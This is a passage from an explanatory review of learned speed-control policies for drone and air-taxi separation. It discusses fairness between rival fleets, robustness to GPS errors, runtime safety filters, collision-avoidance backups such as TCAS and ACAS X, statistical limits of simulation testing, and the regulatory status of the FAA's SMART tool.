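With equal equipment, two learned fleets took 7.4 and 7.5 minutes per delivery, against 5.1 for two rule-based fleets. Sharifi and colleagues describe the learned fleets as both safer and more efficient, but the efficiency claim does not hold for delivery time.

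The claim is based on the reward, which was higher for the learned fleets. The formula subtracts 0.0001 points for each three-second step, so an extra 2.4 minutes in the air lowers the reward by about 0.005 points. A single step spent 300 metres from another drone lowers it by ten times as much. The reward therefore mostly measures how much room the drones keep and how smoothly they fly. An earlier poster, *sUAS Separation Assurance with Mixed Aircraft Equipage and Heterogeneous Tactical Deconfliction Policies* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), similarly attributes the rules' lower score to the fact that they account only for near mid-air collisions.

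The learned fleets may be safer partly because they fly slowly. They averaged about 23 metres per second over the route, compared with about 34 for the rule-based fleets, and a strong drone needs less than half the distance to stop from the lower speed. Capping the rule-based fleets' speed would show how much this matters. But slow flight isn't necessary for safety, because a learned fleet paired with a rule-based one had fewer near mid-air collisions than two learned fleets and took only 5.5 minutes.

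### Does the weaker fleet get a worse deal?

Sharifi and colleagues measure fairness by dividing the shorter of the two fleets' average flight times by the longer, so 100% means that both fleets take equally long on average. Two fleets with learned policies but unequal equipment scored 80.8%. The researchers interpret this as a significant bias in the learned equilibrium against the fleet with weaker equipment.

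However, two rule-based fleets with the same equipment scored 82.4% without any learning. The weak drones are simply slower. Alone at top speed, a strong drone would cover the route in 3.8 minutes and a weak one in 5.7, which would score 67%, so sharing the airspace narrowed the gap.

A better test is how much time each fleet lost to the other traffic. Compared with those top-speed times, the strong learned fleet lost 3.4 minutes per flight and the weak one lost 3.2. These figures are rough because the drones need time to accelerate and the reward slightly discourages top speed. As a share of its top-speed time, the strong fleet lost considerably more. The data give little support to the idea that the learned policies pushed the slower company aside.

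When two learned fleets had the same equipment, fairness averaged 98.4% over five training runs. If company A usually went first in some runs and company B in others, the average would look fair even though every run put one company at a disadvantage. The results for each run would show whether this happened.

The clearest bias appeared between a learned fleet and a rule-based one. The learned fleet took 5.46 minutes and the rule-based fleet took 5.02. The two were equally equipped, so equipment can't be the cause. The rule-based fleet was as fast as it had been with another rule-based fleet, while the learned fleet was delayed.

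### Different goals and uncooperative aircraft

Sharifi and colleagues gave both companies the same reward, but real operators might weigh delay and safety differently. Brittain and Wei studied this case in 2022, in work on what they called heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning. Brittain and colleagues list it among studies in which aircraft prevented losses of separation even when they might be maximising different rewards.

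Brittain (2021), in *Learning-based decision making for safe and scalable autonomous separation assurance*, assumes that aircraft do not know one another's objectives, and gives competing delivery companies and traffic with human pilots as examples. The method learns how intruders behave without relying on communication, so no company has to disclose its policy. In principle this suits rival fleets well, but an aircraft needs time to work out what another intends. When two aircraft are due to reach a crossing at the same time, one may get useful evidence of the other's intent only after the other has changed speed.

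Some aircraft won't react to others at all. In Brittain and colleagues' simulation of air taxis over New York, aircraft without separation software flew their planned speeds and altitudes regardless of nearby traffic. When 95% of aircraft had the software, 5% of the risk remained. If aircraft meet at random, only 0.25% of encounters at that level are between two aircraft without the software, too few to explain the remaining risk. Most of it must have come from encounters in which at least one aircraft could have acted.

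The older attention system did better when 75% of aircraft were equipped. At that level, more than a third of encounters involve one equipped aircraft and one unequipped one. Brittain and colleagues suggest that the older system may adapt better to aircraft that don't respond.

Those unequipped aircraft were still easy to predict, because they held a steady course and the equipped aircraft's observations included their next five waypoints. *Conflict Detection, Resolution, and Collision Avoidance for Decentralized UAV Autonomy* (2026), a review, describes a harder kind of intruder, which shares no information about its intentions, so other aircraft can't predict where it will turn. It may also lack a transponder, in which case they must find it with radar, cameras or similar sensors. The Frisco experiment had no intruders like this, because every drone shared its position, speed and heading.

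### Could an operator gain by being pushy?

None of these experiments trained a fleet to push ahead on purpose, but the Frisco results can be rearranged to show what each company would gain by choosing learned software or fixed rules. The table uses the equal-equipment figures and assumes that swapping the two companies would not change the results.

| | B uses rules | B uses a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
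| A uses rules | 5.05 and 5.05 minutes, 0.53 near mid-air collisions | 5.02 and 5.46 minutes, 0.14 near mid-air collisions |
| A uses a learned policy | 5.46 and 5.02 minutes, 0.14 near mid-air collisions | 7.42 and 7.54 minutes, 0.30 near mid-air collisions |

If company A uses a learned policy, company B does better with rules, because its flights take 5.0 minutes instead of 7.5 and near mid-air collisions fall by about half. If A uses rules, B saves about 25 seconds per flight by also using rules, but near mid-air collisions almost quadruple. Two companies that care mainly about safety would therefore want one fleet to use a learned policy and the other to use rules, and each would prefer to be the one using rules. As in the game of chicken, a company has the advantage if it cannot give way, which here means switching to a learned policy.

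Although the rules were not designed to be aggressive, they gained an advantage because they could not adapt and the learner had to. An operator could create the same advantage deliberately by training its fleet with a larger penalty for delay or a smaller one for close passes. A rival fleet trained alongside it, and still penalized a full point for every near mid-air collision, would learn to yield more often.

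In the earlier crossing example, slowing down scored −1 and a loss of separation −100. An operator that takes turns fairly slows down half the time and averages −0.5. One that always speeds up scores 0 when the other operator yields and −100 when it doesn't, so it does better than taking turns only if the other yields more than 99.5% of the time. A more realistic collision penalty would raise this threshold. Always speeding up would therefore be a very poor choice against an unfamiliar partner.

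Better safety software makes other fleets yield more reliably, which reduces the risk to an operator that flies aggressively. Software that infers other aircraft's intentions could make this problem worse, because it would recognise an aggressive fleet and give way to it. Keeping a policy private offers limited protection, since a rival can observe how it behaves in traffic and train against an imitation.

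If both companies train their fleets to go first, neither gains an advantage and they are back at the outcome that neither wants. Passengers or people on the ground may suffer too. Operators also risk losing their reputations and licences, and no reward function in these studies includes that risk.

An operator could also misreport its drone's position. According to the 2026 review, current ADS-B equipment typically lacks encryption and authentication, which leaves it open to false messages. Where the drone due to reach a merge first has priority, an operator could make others slow down by reporting that its drone was closer to the merge than it was.

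### What a common rule would have to fix

Companies could keep their policies private and still agree on who gives way. Each could then train its own software to decide how early to slow down and by how much. The agreement would have to specify unambiguously who gives way in every group of aircraft that might meet, including groups of three or more.

Ordinary right-of-way rules don't guarantee separation when more than two aircraft meet. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) examines a simplified airspace in which aircraft move along a lattice. Its rules always keep two aircraft apart without communication, but only if no third aircraft is nearby. Adding rules helps only to a point, because the number of possible arrangements grows too fast, and the paper concludes that some mechanism must assign each aircraft a unique priority.

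A serial number can easily give each aircraft a unique priority, as transponder addresses do in TCAS. For speed control, a permanent ranking would be unfair because the aircraft at the bottom would lose time at every crossing. Combining the serial number with the date would change the ranking daily and spread the delay across aircraft.

A "first to arrive goes first" rule rewards speed, although it sounds fairer. A strong drone 1,000 metres from a merge, flying at 44.9 metres per second, will arrive in about 22 seconds. A weak drone only 700 metres away, flying at 30.1 metres per second, needs about 23 seconds, so it would have to yield despite being much closer. Any drone could also accelerate to move up the order. Settling the order at a fixed point on each route would remove that incentive near the merge, but drones might then race to the fixed point.

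The rule should also make both aircraft responsible for resolving a conflict. *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) simulated crewed and uncrewed aircraft in shared airspace and varied which of them had to resolve conflicts. With both avoidance algorithms tested, separation violations were fewest when both kinds of aircraft took part. Those aircraft could turn, but sharing the responsibility matters at least as much in speed control, where one aircraft's speed range may be too narrow to open a gap alone. A rule for speed would have to require one aircraft to slow down and the other to speed up, or at least not to slow down too.

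A rule that every fleet follows can still be unsafe. The two rule-based fleets over Frisco followed the same instructions, but with unequal equipment they had 0.77 near mid-air collisions per episode, the worst result apart from random choice. Regulators would have to test a common rule in dense traffic with mixed equipment, as they would a learned policy.

Industry has started to propose shared rules. SkyGrid's *Enabling Scalable Urban Air Mobility Through Automated Flight Rules* (2026) describes how air taxis, with or without a pilot, could operate in a dedicated class of airspace under automated traffic management. SkyGrid developed the underlying concept with the aircraft makers Boeing and Wisk, and all three companies have a stake in the outcome. If an automated service assigned the order at each crossing, fleets would no longer need matching conventions, but every operator would depend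 on that service and its impartiality.

NASA has proposed a distinct operating mode, called Digital Flight, in which aircraft separate themselves automatically. It argues that the idea is viable only if the regulator can authorise it, and that accountability, the obligation to answer for an action, can help the regulator decide. Accountability is difficult when each company's aircraft learn conventions that other companies don't know. If two drones from different companies passed within 100 metres of each other, each company could show that its drone had behaved just as it did in thousands of safe simulated flights. An investigator could assign responsibility only if both companies had accepted, before the flight, which drone was supposed to give way.

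## Whether the learned policies would be safe outside the simulator

Almost every experiment so far gave the aircraft exact position data, and a failure in a simulator harms nobody. In real airspace, some position reports would be wrong, and something would have to override the network's unsafe decisions.

### When the reported positions are wrong

Each aircraft calculates its position from satellite signals and broadcasts it, and nearby aircraft use that position without checking it. Controllers can check an airliner's position by radar, but small drones lack that check because they rely on Remote ID, a broadcast of each drone's identity and position. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) puts the position errors caused by satellite signals bouncing off tall buildings at 10 to 60 metres.

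One bad reading makes a drone misjudge its own distance to the next crossing, and every drone nearby misjudges that distance too. If several drones are flying among the same buildings, most of the numbers in each one's observation can be wrong at once.

Reflections depend on where a drone is, so neighbouring drones can have different position errors. These change the apparent distance between them, whereas an error that shifted every drone 40 metres north would not. If a position can be wrong by 60 metres both east–west and north–south, the drone may be 85 metres from where it appears to be. Two drones displaced towards each other could then be 170 metres closer than they seem. A reported gap of 260 metres could be only 90, which is within the 100-metre limit that Zongo and colleagues use for a near mid-air collision.

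Position errors can also break a convention about who goes first. Suppose drones A and B are 300 and 310 metres from a merge, and both have learned that the nearer one goes first. If they use the same wrong positions, they still agree on the order, and the errors affect only the gap between them. But if a message is late or lost, each may combine a fresh reading of its own position with an old report of the other's. Each drone's data might then show that drone as the nearer one, and both would speed up.

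### Training against a worst-case disturbance

Zongo and colleagues model bad data as a zero-sum game between the drones and an imaginary adversary. The drones try to collect as much reward as possible, and the adversary tries to reduce it by altering what they observe. At each one-second step, the adversary has probability R of altering a drone's observation. It can change each position coordinate by up to 60 metres, speeds by up to 2 metres per second and headings by up to 5 degrees.

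Finding the most damaging combination of changes would normally require a search at every step. Zongo and colleagues avoid this by using the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Call this estimate *V*. For each number *s*ᵢ in the observation, with a largest allowed error κᵢ, the altered value is

*s*ᵢ − κᵢ × sign(∂*V*/∂*s*ᵢ)

The derivative is the rate at which *V* changes as that number rises. The formula therefore moves every number as far as it can in the direction that lowers *V*. For example, if *V* falls by 0.001 for every metre an intruder moves east, the program reports the intruder 60 metres too far east, which lowers *V* by 0.06. If *V* rises by 0.01 for each extra metre per second of the intruder's speed, the program reports the speed 2 metres per second too low, which lowers *V* by another 0.02. The program needs to calculate the derivatives only once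 to find all the changes.

The formula treats *V* as linear over the range of possible errors. For a smooth *V*, Zongo and colleagues prove that the approximation error is at most proportional to the square of the disturbance. Their critic is piecewise linear, so the formula is exact if the errors stay within one piece, but the guarantee is weaker if they cross into another.

The disturbance is "worst-case" only in the sense that it produces the observation the critic rates lowest, which is generally one where the traffic looks dangerous. The drones therefore train mainly against false alarms. These can cause collisions, since a drone that brakes for no reason may be hit by the one behind it. But an error that made a dangerous intruder look harmless could be worse, and this formula would not normally produce one.

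The researchers first train a network on clean data and freeze a copy. They then train a second network on corrupted data, raising R from 0 to 0.5 in steps. The frozen copy's critic supplies the disturbances so that the adversary's strategy doesn't keep changing. The reward depends on the drones' true positions.

The second stage adds two penalties. The first applies when the network responds differently to clean and corrupted versions of the same situation, and the second applies when its responses to clean data drift from those of the frozen network. With only the first penalty, drones had many near mid-air collisions even when the data were perfect. A network can satisfy that penalty by responding the same way to everything, and the second penalty guards against this. With only the second penalty, performance fell sharply once R exceeded about 0.5.

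Zongo and colleagues tested both networks in BlueSky on two routes, each about 10 kilometres long, that crossed and later merged. Each drone could observe up to five others within 500 metres. The results come from 100 episodes at each level of corruption.

| | Trained on clean data | Trained against disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions stay close to zero until R reaches | about 25% | about 35% |
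| Near mid-air collisions per episode at R = 95% | about 18 | about 5 |

With clean data, the two networks were about equally safe, so the extra training did not obviously reduce safety. The gain in tolerance from 25% to 35% is modest. The difference under extreme corruption is much larger, but no operator would knowingly keep flying in those conditions.

The 35% corruption level was also less severe than it sounds, because the simulator decided afresh every second whether to corrupt an observation, so a drone usually received good data again almost immediately. The chance of five bad observations in a row was about 0.5%. Real interference can last much longer and push a reported position steadily in one direction. Zongo and colleagues expect their method's advantage to shrink as errors become more persistent. They also left out delayed and lost messages. They compared their network only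 with one that had never trained on bad data, and training with ordinary random noise might have worked as well.

### Taking a vote before acting

Other methods leave the network unchanged and add steps around it. In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) trained the 2020 attention network in one simple sector, then used it without further training in three more complicated sectors, B, C and D. They tested two additions that run the network several times, selecting an action each time, before the aircraft acts.

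The first method makes five copies of the observation and adds different random noise to each. The network picks a speed for each copy, and the aircraft follows the majority. The second method uses dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the units in some layers. The network runs five times with different units switched off, and the aircraft draws its action from the results. When the researchers combined the two methods, the network ran 25 times per decision.

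The scores are the average number of aircraft, out of 30, that left the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another.

| Sector | Network alone | With noise | With dropout | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

These are large improvements for methods that need no retraining. In sector C with heavier traffic, the two additions together raised the score from 18.80 to 29.20. But using both was never better than using the more effective one alone, and in sectors C and D it was slightly worse than either alone.

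The first column matters more for judging the earlier results. In unfamiliar sectors, between four and seven of this network's 30 aircraft lost separation, whereas similar networks kept almost all 30 apart in the sectors where they had trained. Even with the best addition, almost four aircraft still lost separation in sector D.

Voting probably helps when a tiny change in the data would change the decision. It can do less about a mistake the network makes consistently, because all the votes come from the same network and will tend to agree.

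### Checking the network's choices

An independent check requires separate software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex architecture, partly because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet possible. In this architecture, a learned controller does the normal work while a monitor watches for danger and, if it detects any, switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

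Aircraft engineers already use related ideas. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies a mathematical safety filter to the VISTA F-16, a research jet, and cites ASTM F3269, an industry standard for such run-time checks. For speed control, though, it is hard to say what the simple controller should do, because an airliner can't stop and a drone that stops in a queue endangers the one behind it.

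Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared two checks on a learned speed policy for delivery drones. Both find the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions. The first overrides the policy's action if it looks unsafe in that situation, while the second gives the policy that situation as input and lets it choose the action.

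The overriding filter uses a safety score, which for two drones is

*h* = *d*² − 100² − α*dc*

where *d* is the distance between them in metres, *c* is the speed at which they are closing in metres per second, and α sets how much the closing speed counts. The filter looks for an action that keeps *h* from shrinking by more than 20% in the next second. Suppose α is 5 and a drone is 300 metres behind another, closing at 20 metres per second. Its score is 50,000. If nobody changes speed, it will be 40,400 a second later, which is just acceptable. By 250 metres, the score would fall by 28% in a second, and the filter would step in.

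This filter gave no measurable improvement. When the researchers set it up for the largest possible errors, it overrode nearly every decision at low levels of signal degradation and still didn't make the drones safer. With α at 20, the drones did worse than with no filter.

Zongo and Wei think the filter disrupted plans that take several steps to work, because it accounts for only the next second. The formula suggests a more specific problem at right-angled crossings. Well before the crossing, a drone improves its own score by slowing down, even if it should go first. If both drones have the filter, it can push both to slow, and they may then arrive together, as A and B did in the earlier example, even though the network had already set the order.

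Giving the network the dangerous version worked much better. The table shows near mid-air collisions per episode of about 65 drones, with a limit of 100 metres.

| Signal degradation | No filter | Corrected observations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Across all the levels of degradation tested, the average fell by about 90%. Unlike the errors in the March study, these were always present, grew with the level of degradation and made the traffic look safer than it was. The counts in the two studies are therefore not comparable, but the second study tests the kind of error that the first mostly left out.

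With clean signals, the corrected observations seem to have led to more near mid-air collisions. The figures correspond to eight over 100 episodes instead of two. A difference that small could be chance, but the rate with clean signals also rose when the filter assumed even larger errors, so excessive caution is a plausible cause. Zongo and Wei also expect the corrections to slow traffic, but did not measure this.

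Their results leave a regulator to choose between the overriding filter, which didn't help but has a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on the network, and the corrected observations, which helped a great deal but whose safety still depends on the network responding sensibly. The filter's guarantee is also limited, because its prediction assumes that the other drone will hold its speed for the next second.

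### TCAS and its successors as a backup

If speed control fails, a collision-avoidance system such as TCAS is the last protection. According to Katz and colleagues, simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 if both carry it and both crews follow its advisories.

ACAS X, the newer family of systems, replaces the hand-written rules of TCAS with a table. For each combination of relative altitude, climb rates, previous advisory and time remaining, the table lists the expected penalty for each possible manoeuvre. Engineers calculate these values by working backwards from the moment of collision, with a large penalty for colliding and smaller ones for alerting the pilots or reversing an advisory. Because positions are uncertain in flight, the system averages the penalties over the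 situations that might be true, then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest average.

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, orders the same climbs and descents as TCAS. ACAS sXu, for small drones, can also order turns. Both kinds of manoeuvre are useful as a backup to a speed-only policy because they can resolve conflicts that speed changes cannot.

In their collision estimate for air taxis, Chen and colleagues assumed a backup that cuts the risk by a factor of 200, more than three times the best figure for TCAS. With a factor of 62, their estimate of one collision for every 40,000 near mid-air collisions becomes one for every 12,400, and with a factor of 8, one for every 1,600. A factor of 200 is optimistic for a safety case, though a newer system might do better than TCAS.

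Multiplying the two layers' success rates also assumes that they fail independently. TCAS measures range by sending a signal to the other aircraft's transponder and timing the reply, so a satellite-navigation error need not affect it. But a drone that has only Remote ID reports could lose both protections at once, because the speed policy and the backup would use the same wrong positions. ACAS X can also take data from radar and cameras, which would reduce this problem but require extra equipment on each drone.

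### Could the backup upset the cooperation?

A backup can make matters worse if people or software give instructions that contradict it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the crew of one followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory. Pilots must now put an advisory ahead of the controller's instructions, and controllers must stop giving separation instructions to an aircraft once they learn it is responding to an advisory. A learned speed policy would need a similar rule that stops it from issuing instructions while an advisory is active.

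Switching off one aircraft's policy doesn't determine how its neighbours respond. Their networks trained only on traffic that stayed on its routes, so they never learned how to respond to an aircraft that turns or climbs away. Brittain and Wei's 2019 system describes an aircraft's position by its route and remaining distance, so it can't represent an aircraft beside the route. Aziz and Wei's network uses relative positions, so it would at least receive sensible values for that aircraft.

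The manoeuvre can also create new conflicts. In the New York simulation, air taxis flew in lanes stacked 300 feet apart, so a short climb could take one into the traffic above. Katz and colleagues note that drones may need an automatic way to return to their original paths without causing further conflicts. In a busy stream, the gap an aircraft left may close before it returns.

The assumptions behind ACAS X don't fit this traffic well either. Its table treats an intruder's accelerations as random, but an aircraft with a learned policy changes speed in response to others. When there are several intruders, ACAS X chooses the manoeuvre whose worst result is least bad, and if every direction is equally dangerous it may choose none. Encounters with several intruders are rare today, but they would be common in the traffic these policies are meant for.

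None of the learning studies described so far tested its policy together with TCAS or ACAS X. The closest evidence comes from Zongo and Wei's overriding filter, which suggests that outside commands can interfere with learned cooperation. But that filter looked only one second ahead and could only change speeds, whereas a real backup would act in the final minute before a collision, with stronger manoeuvres. A learned policy and a real backup might work well together, and simulating them together would be a fairly easy way to find out.

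### What 200 episodes can prove

Brittain and Wei's score of 29.99 out of 30, the best known in this field, probably reflects one failed episode out of 200. It means that 99.97% of the 6,000 aircraft left safely. They did not count conflicts, and if most flights never had one, the percentage of conflicts resolved would be lower than 99.97%.

A small number of failures can also be luck. If the true chance of failure per episode is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* episodes is

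(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no failures in 200 episodes drops to 5% when *p*, the chance of failure per episode, is about 1.5%. Brittain and Wei's perfect score in the merging sector is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of one episode in 67. For the crossing sector, which had one failure, the limit is just under 2.4%. When there are no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so 100 drone episodes without a near mid-air collision would still allow a rate of up to about 3% per episode.

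Aviation safety involves far smaller numbers. Under the usual reading of US and European rules for airliners, a system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Katz and colleagues put the actual rate of mid-air collisions involving jet transports at a similar order, about one in 650 million flight hours.

To compare these with the 2019 test, suppose each aircraft spent ten minutes in the sector. The 6,000 flights would then total 1,000 hours, and even with a perfect record, the true rate could be as high as one loss of separation every 330 hours or so. A loss of separation is much less serious than a collision, but even if only one in 10,000 led to a collision, the test could not rule out a collision every 3.3 million hours, about 200 times the rate in service.

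Supporting a target of one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure. The world's jet transports fly about 75 million hours a year, so they would need 40 years to fly that many. In a simulator, three billion hours is 600 million episodes like those used in 2019. The 2020 system ran 100,000 training episodes in three to five hours. At that speed, the simulation would take two to three and a half years, or a few months with ten times as many computers.

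The number of episodes is therefore a solvable problem, but all of them would take place in the simulator, which is a harder problem. Guo and colleagues' network lost four to seven aircraft out of 30 when only the routes changed, and no amount of testing on the original routes would have revealed this.

### Looking for rare failures

Developers of collision-avoidance systems don't have to wait for rare events to occur. Katz and colleagues describe importance sampling, in which testers make dangerous encounters more common than in reality and then correct for it. If a certain encounter appears 1,000 times too often, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. Another method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways a system could fail.

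Such tests need a realistic model of how aircraft behave near one another. The models behind ACAS X came from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. Nobody has equivalent data for dense drone or air-taxi traffic, because that traffic doesn't exist yet. Many of these models also generate only pairs of aircraft, so they wouldn't reveal a failure that involves a third aircraft, such as the follower in the earlier example.

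Formal verification can prove that a network never produces certain wrong outputs. Researchers have used it on neural networks that compress the ACAS X table, for instance to check that the network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. An equally simple property is harder to write for speed control, because "slow down when an intruder is close" would be wrong for the aircraft that should go first.

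Flight tests would also be needed. The team developing ACAS Xa had already simulated it extensively when they flew 279 scripted encounters and later carried the system around the United States for nine months. The flights still led to changes in its alerts and tracking.

### Regulation and flight in 2026

No learned speed policy of this kind has an obvious route to approval. In 2024 EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published guidance for machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. An aircraft that chose its own speed without a pilot or controller would probably be one of those more autonomous systems. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning. The policies described here would stop learning before then, which should make them easier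 to assess. Neither document is binding.

In October 2025, Katz and colleagues wrote that certifying systems with neural networks would need new regulatory processes, and suggested learning from the existing ones. For TCAS and ACAS X, regulators, manufacturers, operators and unions first agreed on a common standard, which includes the decision logic. Regulators then told manufacturers how to build compliant equipment and approved its installation on each type of aircraft. After that, organisations such as the FAA and EUROCONTROL kept monitoring the advisories issued in service.

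Regulators accepted ACAS X even though its logic is a table of optimised numbers rather than a set of rules that a person can read. They could approve a shared network in the same way, with its weights as part of the published standard. That would also solve the problem of rival fleets using incompatible conventions, provided that companies were willing to give up their private policies.

The evidence for learned speed control still comes from simulations, and none of the studies described so far flew a cooperating group of real aircraft under such a policy. NASA was also working in simulation in 2025, when *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues) described a test environment for a learned separation service. But intended users such as Zipline and Wing already deliver packages in the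 United States with drones that fly beyond their operators' sight.

The FAA now uses an AI tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), to plan traffic flows, but it does not use AI to separate aircraft. It gave the contract for SMART to Air Space Intelligence in June 2026 (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The tool predicts where demand will exceed capacity and recommends different routes or departure times, so it is closer to Chen and colleagues' ground delays than to their learned speed control.

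People review SMART's recommendations before they affect any aircraft. According to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre, which forwards them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, as saying, "Humans will separate airplanes."

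SMART began limited operations around Washington on 21 September 2026. On 10 November, the FAA announced it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres. According to the agency, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. More than two dozen members of Congress had called for a pause and asked how the FAA had tested the system for safety and trained its staff. Pope reports that the FAA did not answer them in its November announcement.
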